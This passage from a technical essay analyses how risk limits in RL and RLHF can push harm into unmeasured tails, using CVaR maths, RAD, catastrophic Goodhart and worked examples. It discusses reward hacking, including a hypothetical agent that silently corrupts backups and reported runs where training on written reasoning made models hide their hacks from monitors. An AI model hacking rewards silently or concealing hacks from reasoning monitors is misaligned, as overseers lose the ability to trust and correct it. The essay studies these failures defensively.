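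A CVaR limit of zero at α = 5% would exclude this model, whose CVaR is 15.4. But if the cost of 40 occurred in only one reply in 1,000, CVaR would also be −0.18, and the model would meet the limit. Negative costs therefore allow the same offsetting that weakened CVaR limits for traders.

### What a learned cost measures

Annotators say which reply is worse, but not by how much. The cost model converts their choices to numbers with the Bradley–Terry formula:

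P(people judge y₁ more harmful than y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(c(y₂) − c(y₁)))

A cost gap of 5 means that 99.3% of judgements agree. A gap of 10 means about one dissenting judgement in 22,000, and a gap of 20 about one in 485 million. Nobody collects enough comparisons of the same pair to tell a gap of 10 from a gap of 20. Comparisons with replies of intermediate harmfulness help spread out the scale, but the costs still measure how consistently people rank replies. If nearly everyone agrees that a rude reply and working instructions for a poison are each worse than a polite reply, both gaps are large. The CVaR of such a cost is therefore not the average severity of the worst replies.

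The cost signal leaves out some harms because annotators can't see them. A program with a hidden security flaw may look like a sound one. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* cites a finding that RLHF can even make incorrect answers more convincing.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) writes true utility as the learned reward plus an error, and lists how optimization amplifies this error among the field's most important open problems. True harm can likewise be written as the learned cost plus an error, and a limit on any statistic of the cost does not constrain that error.

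A hypothetical coding agent shows how a risk limit could push harm into a tail that the cost model doesn't measure. The agent's fastest method earns a reward of 10 and causes a harm of 30 in 6% of tasks, which the cost model scores correctly. A second method earns 9 and silently corrupts a backup in 1% of tasks, with a harm of 1,000 that the cost model scores as zero. A careful method earns 7 and causes no harm. Without a limit, the agent uses the first method. A CVaR limit of 25 at α = 5% rules that method out, and the agent switches to the second. Its recorded CVaR falls from 30 to zero, but its true CVaR rises to 200. Lowering α or squaring the cost wouldn't help, because the recorded cost of the second method is always zero.

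### Limits on the worst replies

Several newer methods replace the average with a statistic of the tail. Chaudhary and colleagues maximize the average reward of the worst replies, with a gradual start like the one Greenberg and colleagues used for their maze agent. Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2 and GPT-J, both small and now very old, to continue film reviews positively and toxic comments without toxicity.

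They sorted the prompts from most to least negative or toxic and compared the results with ordinary RLHF. The risk-averse models did better overall, especially on the riskiest prompts. This comparison gives more detail than a single mean, but it still measures average behaviour on hard prompts. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), the training objective concerns the worst share of replies, which could be rare bad replies to easy prompts.

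Chaudhary and colleagues wanted coherent continuations, but the sentiment score they used rewards cheerful wording even when the text contradicts itself. In one of their examples, the prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, and broke off after "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved" and a remark about college. This reply scored +0.69, while the ordinary model's scored −1.50.

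*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) instead samples low-reward replies more often, so that rare failures contribute more to training. This helps with failures that the reward model recognizes, but a harmful reply with a high reward would not be sampled more often.

RAD, a method from Chittepu and colleagues, compares whole cost distributions. It starts from first-order stochastic dominance, which requires the trained model's cost to be no higher than the starting model's at any quantile. If this holds, no spectral risk measure gets worse. These measures, which include the mean and CVaR, are weighted averages of the quantiles, with weights that never decrease towards the high-cost tail.

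RAD replaces strict dominance with a constraint that is easier to optimize:

∫ (Q₀(q) − Q(q))⁺ dq ≥ κ

Here Q₀(q) and Q(q) are the cost quantiles of the starting model and the trained model, and κ is the required improvement. The integral adds up the quantiles where the trained model is better, but counts zero wherever it is worse. Chittepu and colleagues note that a positive value doesn't by itself establish dominance.

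This means the constraint can accept a model that shifts harm into the tail. Suppose the starting model behaves like policy A, with a harm of 30 in 10% of replies, and the trained model like policy B, with a harm of 500 in 4%. B is better between the 90% and 96% quantiles, which gives it a credit of 30 × 0.06 = 1.8. A model that halved A's harm to 15 would get only 15 × 0.10 = 1.5. A constraint with κ = 1.8 accepts B and rejects the model that halved A's harm. It would still accept B if B's harm were 5 million.

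RAD can also give the tail more weight. With the weights that correspond to CVaR at α = 5%, B's credit is 6 and the milder model's is 15, so a suitable κ now excludes B. But a model that caused a harm of 5 million in 0.1% of replies would get a credit of 29.4, almost as much as the 30 that a harmless model gets. The KL penalty and the limited range of a real cost model make such extremes less likely, but the constraint alone does not prevent them.

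RAD produced less harmful replies than Safe RLHF and remained competitive in helpfulness. It also did better on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from outside the training data. These results are encouraging evidence against an overall increase in harm, but they don't test the possibility above. Testing it would require an independent judge, not just the trained cost model, to rate the severity of the worst replies.

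Not every successor to Safe RLHF addresses the tail. HC-RLHF still constrains expected cost, although *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it as giving a high-confidence safety guarantee. The guarantee guards against an unlucky sample that makes the average cost look lower than it is.

CVaR's extra weight on the tail also makes errors in the cost model matter more. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) points out that earlier theory assumed nobody had manipulated the comparisons. If the cost model underrates 1% of replies by 10, the mean is too low by 0.1, but CVaR at α = 5% can be too low by 2.

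### Rare replies with extreme rewards

The KL penalty should limit such errors by keeping the language model's replies close to those the reward model was trained on. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail when the errors have a heavy tail.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each reply has become, taken over the trained model's replies. If training raises the probability of some kind of reply from q to a still small p, this adds about p × ln(p/q) to the penalty. Replies that are still rare after training therefore add little, even if training has made them thousands of times more likely.

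The proof starts by raising the total probability of all replies with a reward above some high level t to 1/t. These replies then contribute at least 1 to the mean reward, however large t is. The penalty is at most −ln(q)/t, where q is their original total probability. If the reward distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that q eventually falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at), then −ln(q) grows more slowly than t, and the penalty shrinks to zero as t grows. Raising the probability to c/t instead makes the contribution at least c, so the mean reward can be made arbitrarily high with an arbitrarily small penalty.

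The table applies this to a heavy tail with q = 1/t³ and a light one with q = e^(−t). In each row, the mean reward rises by about 1 to 1.5. The last column shows the Rényi divergence of order 2, an alternative penalty.

| Reward level t | New probability | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail | Rényi, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 0.94 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 1.0 | 9.2 |
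| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.0 | 13.8 |

When the tail is heavy, a language model can get the same gain for an ever smaller KL penalty by giving replies that are rarer and more extreme. Armstrong and Brigo's trader could similarly take larger and rarer losses without using more of the CVaR limit.

Kwa and colleagues write the learned reward as true utility plus an error. If utility has a light tail and the error a heavy one, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while barely diverging from the starting model and providing no more utility than it does. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization fails to increase utility. A reply whose reward far exceeds its utility could be dangerous or just gibberish.

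The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues use a toy model to suggest how it might. In the model, the AI controls the quality of its replies, how often it hacks the reward (exploits flaws in it) and how extreme each hack is. Under a cap on KL, it can get more reward by making hacks more extreme while either hacking less often or lowering the quality of its other replies. They expect quality to suffer most. This is the closest their argument comes to tail shifting, though it is the error in the reward that becomes more extreme.

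### Evidence on reward tails

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, and found that the trade in the table was a very bad one for these models. Using the best sequence in 1% of replies would have raised mean reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13.

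Light tails are not enough to make optimization safe, however. The researchers' guarantee that utility will rise also requires the error to be independent of utility, which they consider unrealistic. If only mediocre replies have large errors, the highest scores go to overrated mediocre replies, and selecting more strongly for high scores barely improves utility. They suggest that this dependence may be one reason earlier experiments found that too much optimization made replies worse.

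Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, studied the Rényi penalty. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the average squared probability ratio, π/π₀, over the starting model's replies. Because the ratio is squared, a large ratio can add a lot to the penalty even if the reply is rare, so in the table the penalty rises as KL falls. They prove that a cap on Rényi divergence also caps the gain in reward if the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. The power-law tail in the table is heavier than that, but a cap at order 2 still limits the gain because the variance is finite.

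They tested this by making a reward model's tail artificially heavy, raising the size of each score to a power of up to 10 while preserving the ranking of replies. A second, stronger reward model, which was not used in training, also scored the replies. With a KL penalty, the training reward kept rising while the second model's score first rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, the second model's score generally rose and levelled off.

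The comparison somewhat favours Rényi divergence because both penalties had a weight of 1 and Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL divergence. Part of its benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also trained a model to attack a reward model with strings of tokens that didn't have to form meaningful text. The attack produced a heavier upper tail under KL than under Rényi, and again the judge's score eventually fell only under KL. So a reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary replies may still give extreme scores to replies that an optimizer finds. The attack was deliberately artificial, because the reward model received neither the prompt nor normally decoded text.

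Another remedy is to change the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar replies, and found that it needed no KL penalty, while an ordinary reward model gave much worse results without one. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) instead sets the reward to the predicted probability that people would prefer the reply to a reference reply. This reward always lies between 0 and 1, so its error can't have a heavy tail.

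But bounding the reward can also hide how severe a harm is. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose designers clip its profits and losses to a fixed range. The agent then receives the same reward however far a loss exceeds that range, so premise 1 holds here too.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

During a training run at Google, behaviour stopped showing up in a signal that had captured it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of reward hacking. If training also puts pressure on the reasoning itself, the model may learn to hack the reward without mentioning it in its reasoning.

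Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates this effect from one small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

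If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, silent hacks became about four times as common, while openly discussed hacks fell by only about a tenth. Most of the fall in hacking-related terms would then reflect less discussion per hack. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement even though its behaviour had got worse.

A simple calculation shows how such pressure can favour silent hacks, and why increasing it might not help. Suppose a hack earns an extra reward g, and mentioning the hack incurs a penalty λ. An open hack then earns g − λ, a silent hack earns g, and an honest attempt earns nothing extra, so the silent hack earns the most for every positive λ. In the earlier example with policies A and B, a high enough λ would have made the harmless policy best. Here it would not, because the penalty never applies to the silent hack.

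In a comparable Google run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training after the reasoning was no longer visible. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention hacks less. It is weaker evidence that the pressure caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking, since models can learn to hack more during training without that pressure.

The run shows that optimizing against a signal can reduce the signal without reducing the behaviour behind it, as harm moved from a recorded form to an unrecorded one. Google used the run to estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, not to test a quantile limit. The figures measure how often hacks occurred and went unmentioned, not how much damage each could do, so they don't show whether the worst cases also became more severe.

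A model's reasoning can stop reflecting its behaviour even when training doesn't penalise what the reasoning mentions. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a reproduction with open-source models, adding a KL penalty led models to hack while their reasoning described a genuine attempt at the problem. This may be because ordinary-looking reasoning keeps a model close to its starting point over hundreds of tokens, while the hack itself may change only a few.

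## Choosing a limit and checking whether the tail has shifted

A limit on recorded cost cannot constrain harm that the cost signal misses, such as silent reward hacks. A designer can prevent tail shifting in recorded harm by making any one of the four premises false, but this lowers reward or requires more data or computation.

### Limits at several levels

Premise 1 is that the limit ignores severity in some region of the harm distribution. The simplest response is to add quantile limits further into the tail. A designer might allow harm above 25 in at most 5% of episodes, above 1,000 in at most 0.1% and above 10,000 in at most 0.01%. Alexander, Baptista and Yan (2012), in *When more is less*, proved that under certain conditions several VaR limits control CVaR better than one does. In their numerical tests, the highest CVaR permitted was notably smaller with several limits than with one.

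Policies B (a harm of 500 in 4% of episodes) and C (15,000 in 0.01%) still pass all three limits in the example. An agent could also pass them while causing a harm of 1,000 in 4.9% of episodes, 10,000 in another 0.09%, and harm of any size in a further 0.01%.

Another option is to cap the probability of exceeding each harm level x, an approach that *Adjusted Expected Shortfall* (Burzoni, Munari and Wang, 2020) attributes to Bignozzi and co-authors. The protection this gives depends heavily on how fast the cap falls as x grows. Caps of 1.25/x and 31.25/x² both equal 5% at a harm of 25, but the first allows an infinite mean, while the second limits CVaR at α = 5% to 50. However, the second cap allows harm above 15,000 only once in 7.2 million episodes, and confirming that takes about 22 million harmless episodes.

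Burzoni and colleagues limit CVaR at several tail masses. They compare two normally distributed losses, one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.125, the other with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Both have a CVaR of 1.33 at α = 1%, but at α = 0.25% their CVaRs are 1.39 and 1.55, so a second limit at that level can separate them. *Risk measures based on target risk profiles* (2024) starts from the same weakness of CVaR and extends the use of several limits to other risk measures.

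With a CVaR limit of 30 at α = 5% and another of 1,000 at α = 0.01%, policy A (a harm of 30 in 10% of episodes) passes, and B and C fail. For events rarer than 0.01%, though, the limit again constrains only probability times harm, so an event that occurs once in a million episodes could cause a harm of 100,000 and still meet the limit.

Adding outer limits need not reduce reward much. Burzoni and colleagues found that, on US stock indices from 1999 to 2020, adding a limit at α = 1% to one at 5% made little difference to measured risk most of the time, but raised it visibly in the crises of 2000, 2008 and 2020. They suggest that regulators who add outer limits could relax the innermost one, to avoid penalizing firms that are careful about their tails. The main drawback is the amount of data needed, because the outermost limit takes the most episodes to check.

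### Using the unlimited agent as a benchmark

A benchmark distribution can set a limit at every tail mass α. Second-order stochastic dominance requires the agent's CVaR to be no higher than the benchmark's at every α. If the benchmark is the harm of the same agent trained without a limit, this constraint rules out tail shifting by definition. If the agent trained without a limit behaves like policy A, then policies B and C both fail, because their CVaRs at a very small α are 500 and 15,000, compared with 30 for A.

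First-order dominance, which RAD approximates for language models, is stricter because it compares every quantile. If the benchmark causes a harm of 60 in half its episodes and none in the rest, an agent that always causes a harm of 20 satisfies second-order dominance but not first-order, because at the lower quantiles it causes a harm of 20 and the benchmark causes none.

The unlimited agent always satisfies both constraints, so neither reduces harm by itself and the designer still needs another limit. Both also require a second agent and good estimates of two tails. RAD represents each cost distribution by quantiles of sampled replies and compares them through optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into the other with the least total movement of probability. Chittepu and colleagues solve a smoothed version of that problem iteratively to get a gradient for training.

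### Spectral and entropic measures

The quantile weights in a spectral measure can grow without bound in the tail. If the weight is 1/(2√u), where u is the share of outcomes beyond a given quantile, a harm of H with probability p scores H√p. In the entropic measure, the weight depends on the size of the harm instead.

The table also includes the Loss Sensitive Expected Shortfall that Herdegen and Khan proposed. It is the largest value, over all α, of CVaR minus b(1/α − 1), where b sets the measure's sensitivity.

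| Measure | A: 30 in 10% | C: 15,000 in 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 5% | 30 | 30 |
| Spectral, weight 1/(2√u) | 9.5 | 150 |
| Entropic, γ = 0.01 | 3.4 | 14,079 |
| Entropic, γ = 0.0001 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Loss Sensitive, b = 1 | 21 | 5,001 |
| Loss Sensitive, b = 2 | 12 | 1.5 |

The settings can matter more than the choice of measure. With γ = 0.0001, the entropic measure barely distinguishes A from C. The Loss Sensitive measure gives a rare harm extra weight only if its probability times its size exceeds b. For C that product is 1.5, so with b = 2, C scores better than A. If C's harm doubled to 30,000, its score would rise from 1.5 to 10,002.

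The spectral measure still allows some trade of lower frequency for higher severity. For example, a harm of 1.5 million that occurs once in 100 million episodes also scores 150. The entropic measure with γ = 0.01 allows almost no such trade. Under a limit of 25, the permitted probability of a harm of 15,000 is below one in 10^65, so in practice the limit bans harms of that size.

The main difficulty is getting enough data. A test of 1,000 episodes of policy C usually gives an entropic score of zero, and a single harmful episode raises it to about 14,300. Computation is less of an obstacle, at least for portfolios. In *Portfolio Selection with Multiple Spectral Risk Constraints*, Abad and Iyengar (2014) propose a gradient-based algorithm that handles several such limits efficiently.

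An evaluator who doesn't trust the most extreme observations may prefer a measure that excludes them. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022), a framework for bounding a model's losses, includes a VaR interval, which averages VaR over a range of levels and is useful when the right cutoff for outliers is unclear. But policy C's average VaR between the 95% and 99.9% levels is zero, and premise 1 holds again above 99.9%.

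### A charge for harm alongside the limit

A designer can keep the quantile limit and make severe harm unprofitable, so that premises 2 and 4 no longer hold. In the earlier training example, A earned 10, B earned 9 and a harmless policy earned 7. The best mixture under the quantile limit was five-sixths B and one-sixth A.

Suppose the designer also subtracts 0.05 from the reward for each unit of mean harm. A now scores 9.85, B scores 8 and the harmless policy still scores 7. The best mixture within the limit is now half A and half the harmless policy, which scores 8.43, compared with 8.31 for the old mixture.

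The task reward, before subtracting the charge, falls from 9.17 to 8.5, while mean harm falls from 17 to 1.5 and CVaR at α = 5% falls from 343 to 30. Any charge above about 0.043 produces the same switch. The designer has to guess a suitable charge, which is Ray and colleagues' objection to fixed penalties. Here, though, the quantile limit still controls the violation rate if the guess is poor.

A penalty on mean harm does little to deter policy C, which would incur a penalty of only 0.075. Penalties that grow faster than harm and limits that the designer re-evaluates during the episode can do more, under the conditions already described for traders.

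### Limits that must hold in every episode

Premise 3 fails if the agent has no permitted way to cause severe harm. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) aims to keep total cost within budget with probability one. It adds the remaining budget to the state and makes the task cost infinite once the budget drops below zero. Because step costs are never negative, an episode that exceeds its budget can't recover, so checking the budget at every step is equivalent to checking it at the end.

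The method changes the environment without changing the learning algorithm, so it works with most algorithms. A policy trained with one budget can also generalize to other budgets.

It is infeasible if every policy has some chance of exceeding the budget. The theory in the paper covers transitions with Gaussian noise, which can push a robot any distance with some tiny probability. If the noise can push the robot into a hazard often enough to use up the budget, every policy has infinite expected cost, so a careful robot scores the same as a reckless one. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary has the same problem, because it gives every possible reply some probability.

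In practice, Sootla and colleagues replace infinity with a large number n, and prove that the optimal values approach those of the original problem as n grows. The penalty after a breach is n per step, however much harm follows. Where some breaches are unavoidable, the penalty therefore doesn't reflect their severity, much as with a quantile limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for a breach at step 300 is also only about 5% of the penalty for one at the start.

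This method can greatly reduce reward. Tetteh and Fleming based their four budget-as-state runs on it, and in those runs, among others, the return fell towards zero and the tail was still unsafe.

A hard cap on each step, such as a top speed or a maximum payment, is easier to enforce. But it limits an episode's total harm only to the cap times the number of steps, so an agent that may transfer at most 100 at a time can still lose 100,000 over 1,000 transfers. An agent can't guarantee even a per-step cap if other people can cause the harm, as when a car hits a stationary robot.

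### Stress scenarios and the ones left out

Banks supplement VaR with stress tests, which calculate what a portfolio would lose in specified scenarios. A limit on those losses counts some severe harm that VaR ignores, so it works against premise 4. Alexander, Baptista and Yan (2011), in *Bank Regulation and Stability*, measured how much tail risk a portfolio can still have under both kinds of limit.

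They used monthly returns from 1982 to 2006 on Treasury bills, government bonds, corporate bonds and six stock portfolios. They allowed short selling, with each asset's weight between −50% and 150%. The stress scenarios were the 1987 stock market crash and the market's fall after the September 2001 attacks, the two historical events that banks used most often.

At each of 101 levels of expected return, they found the portfolio with the lowest CVaR at α = 1% and set the limits at that portfolio's VaR and stress losses. They then searched for the highest-CVaR portfolio that had the same expected return and met those limits. The table gives the difference between the two CVaRs, in percentage points of portfolio value per month.

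| Limits | Average extra CVaR | Largest extra CVaR | Average extra, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR only | 3.9 | 9.6 | 106% |
| Stress scenarios only | 15.5 | 27.0 | 505% |
| Both | 2.0 | 4.0 | 57% |

The combination works much better than either limit alone, but it still allows CVaR to be more than 50% higher than necessary. Setting tight limits without considering expected return doesn't solve this. With VaR and both stress losses capped at 4%, the average extra CVaR was 6.6 points, and the highest attainable return fell from 2.16% to 1.59% a month.

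Stress limits alone fail because they restrict losses only in the chosen scenarios. One permitted portfolio gained 0.3% in the 1987 crash and 6.9% in September 2001, yet its CVaR was 22.6%. The minimum CVaR for the same expected return was 1.5%. Such portfolios generally had large short positions in stocks, and these positions gain in a crash but can lose heavily in other months.

Adding the 1997 Asian crisis and the 1998 Russian crisis as scenarios made little difference. The number of free choices that remain helps to explain why. Nine weights that add up to 100% leave eight free choices. Fixing the losses in two scenarios reduces that to six, and fixing them in four reduces it to four. The limits became less effective when Alexander and colleagues increased the number of assets to thirteen, which leaves ten free choices under two scenarios.

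These figures show how much tail risk the limits permit, not how much banks would choose to take, and they don't include a comparison with banks that have no limits. The 2011 version still concludes that the Basel framework did not promote bank stability. In a later version with the same title, Alexander, Baptista and Yan (2012) conclude only that the framework's treatment of tail risk could be improved considerably, which fits the evidence better.

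A developer who trains an agent against a fixed list of dangerous scenarios has a similar problem. It helps to reserve some scenarios for testing. If the agent causes less harm in the training scenarios but more in the reserved ones than an agent trained without the scenario limits, training with those limits has probably moved harm into the reserved scenarios.

### A test for a shifted tail

Basak and Shapiro's model predicts a recognizable harm distribution under a quantile limit. Outcomes bunch at the limit, few or none fall just beyond it, and severe outcomes have a total probability close to α.

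This pattern is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish a shift. The evaluator also needs to compare agents trained with the limit to agents trained the same way without it. The comparison should use fresh test episodes and cover the violation rate, the mean excess beyond the line, and the frequency and size of the largest harms.

The returns should again be similar. Tetteh and Fleming call this a comparison at held return and set no universal tolerance because reward scales differ between tasks. If the limit reduces return a lot, the evaluator can also compare the limited agent with earlier checkpoints of the unlimited agent that have similar returns. That comparison is weaker because an early checkpoint may also be clumsier.

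In an invented example, harm takes only five values, and the limit allows harm above 25 in 5% of episodes. An evaluator runs 10,000 test episodes for an unlimited agent and for two limited agents, X and Y.

| | No limit | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 100 | 97 | 97 |
| Episodes with harm 0 | 8,600 | 8,610 | 8,510 |
| Episodes with harm 24 | 200 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with harm 35 | 900 | 190 | 20 |
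| Episodes with harm 200 | 250 | 250 | 270 |
| Episodes with harm 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Violation rate | 12% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Mean excess, violating episodes only | 85 | 193 | 495 |
| Mean excess, all episodes | 10.2 | 9.4 | 24.2 |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 214 | 214 | 510 |

Both limited agents have the predicted pattern: many episodes with a harm of 24, fewer at 35, and a remainder just under 5%. The mean excess in violating episodes has more than doubled for both. Only Y has shifted its tail, though, because X has just moved mild violations below the line, and its severe episodes are exactly as common as before. Averaging the excess over all episodes, with zero for those below the line, avoids the false alarm for X.

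CVaR at α = 5% also separates X from Y, but a smaller exchange could change it too little to notice. If 100 of the unlimited agent's episodes with a harm of 200 changed, 20 to a harm of 1,000 and 80 to no harm, its CVaR would rise by less than 3%, while harms of 1,000 would become 40% more common. The largest harms therefore need to be counted separately.

The difference between 50 and 200 episodes with a harm of 1,000 is far too large to be sampling noise. But the 10,000 episodes might all come from one trained policy, and another training run could turn out differently, so each run should count as one observation. Even if the limit has no effect, all the limited runs will look worse than all the unlimited ones by chance one time in 20 with three runs per group, and one time in 252 with five.

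Detecting a shift as modest as the one in Basak and Shapiro's model requires much more testing. If a harm occurs in 0.5% of episodes, detecting a 10% increase at two standard errors takes about 160,000 episodes per group, even ignoring differences between runs.

### Other causes of the same pattern

Several harmless or unrelated causes can leave a gap in the distribution or a small, severe remainder:

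- Failures may be all or nothing. A robot that runs slightly above a speed threshold can incur a cost on almost every step, and one that runs slightly below it incurs none. This may explain the separate clusters that Tetteh and Fleming found on HalfCheetah under an expected-cost limit.
- The agent may have stopped doing its task. On PointPush1, SAC-Lagrangian had a return of zero, a mean cost of 8 and a tail of 76, so about 95% of its harm fell in the worst tenth of episodes. It, too, had no quantile limit.
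- The evaluator may have pooled different policies. If one of 20 training runs fails badly and the rest are safe, the combined results contain a severe remainder of about 5%.
- The environment may stop an episode when it reaches the line. Outcomes then bunch there, but without a severe remainder.
- The cost signal may have a maximum. Severe episodes then pile up at that maximum, which can also hide further growth in harm.

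Changing the limit helps distinguish these causes from an effect of the limit. If the evaluator retrains the agents with the line at 40 instead of 25, a cluster caused by the limit should move to 40. If α falls from 5% to 2%, the severe remainder should shrink to about 2%. Clusters that come from a speed threshold or a maximum score should stay where they are. But Agent X would also respond to these changes, so the evaluator still has to compare the severe harms with those of the unlimited agent.
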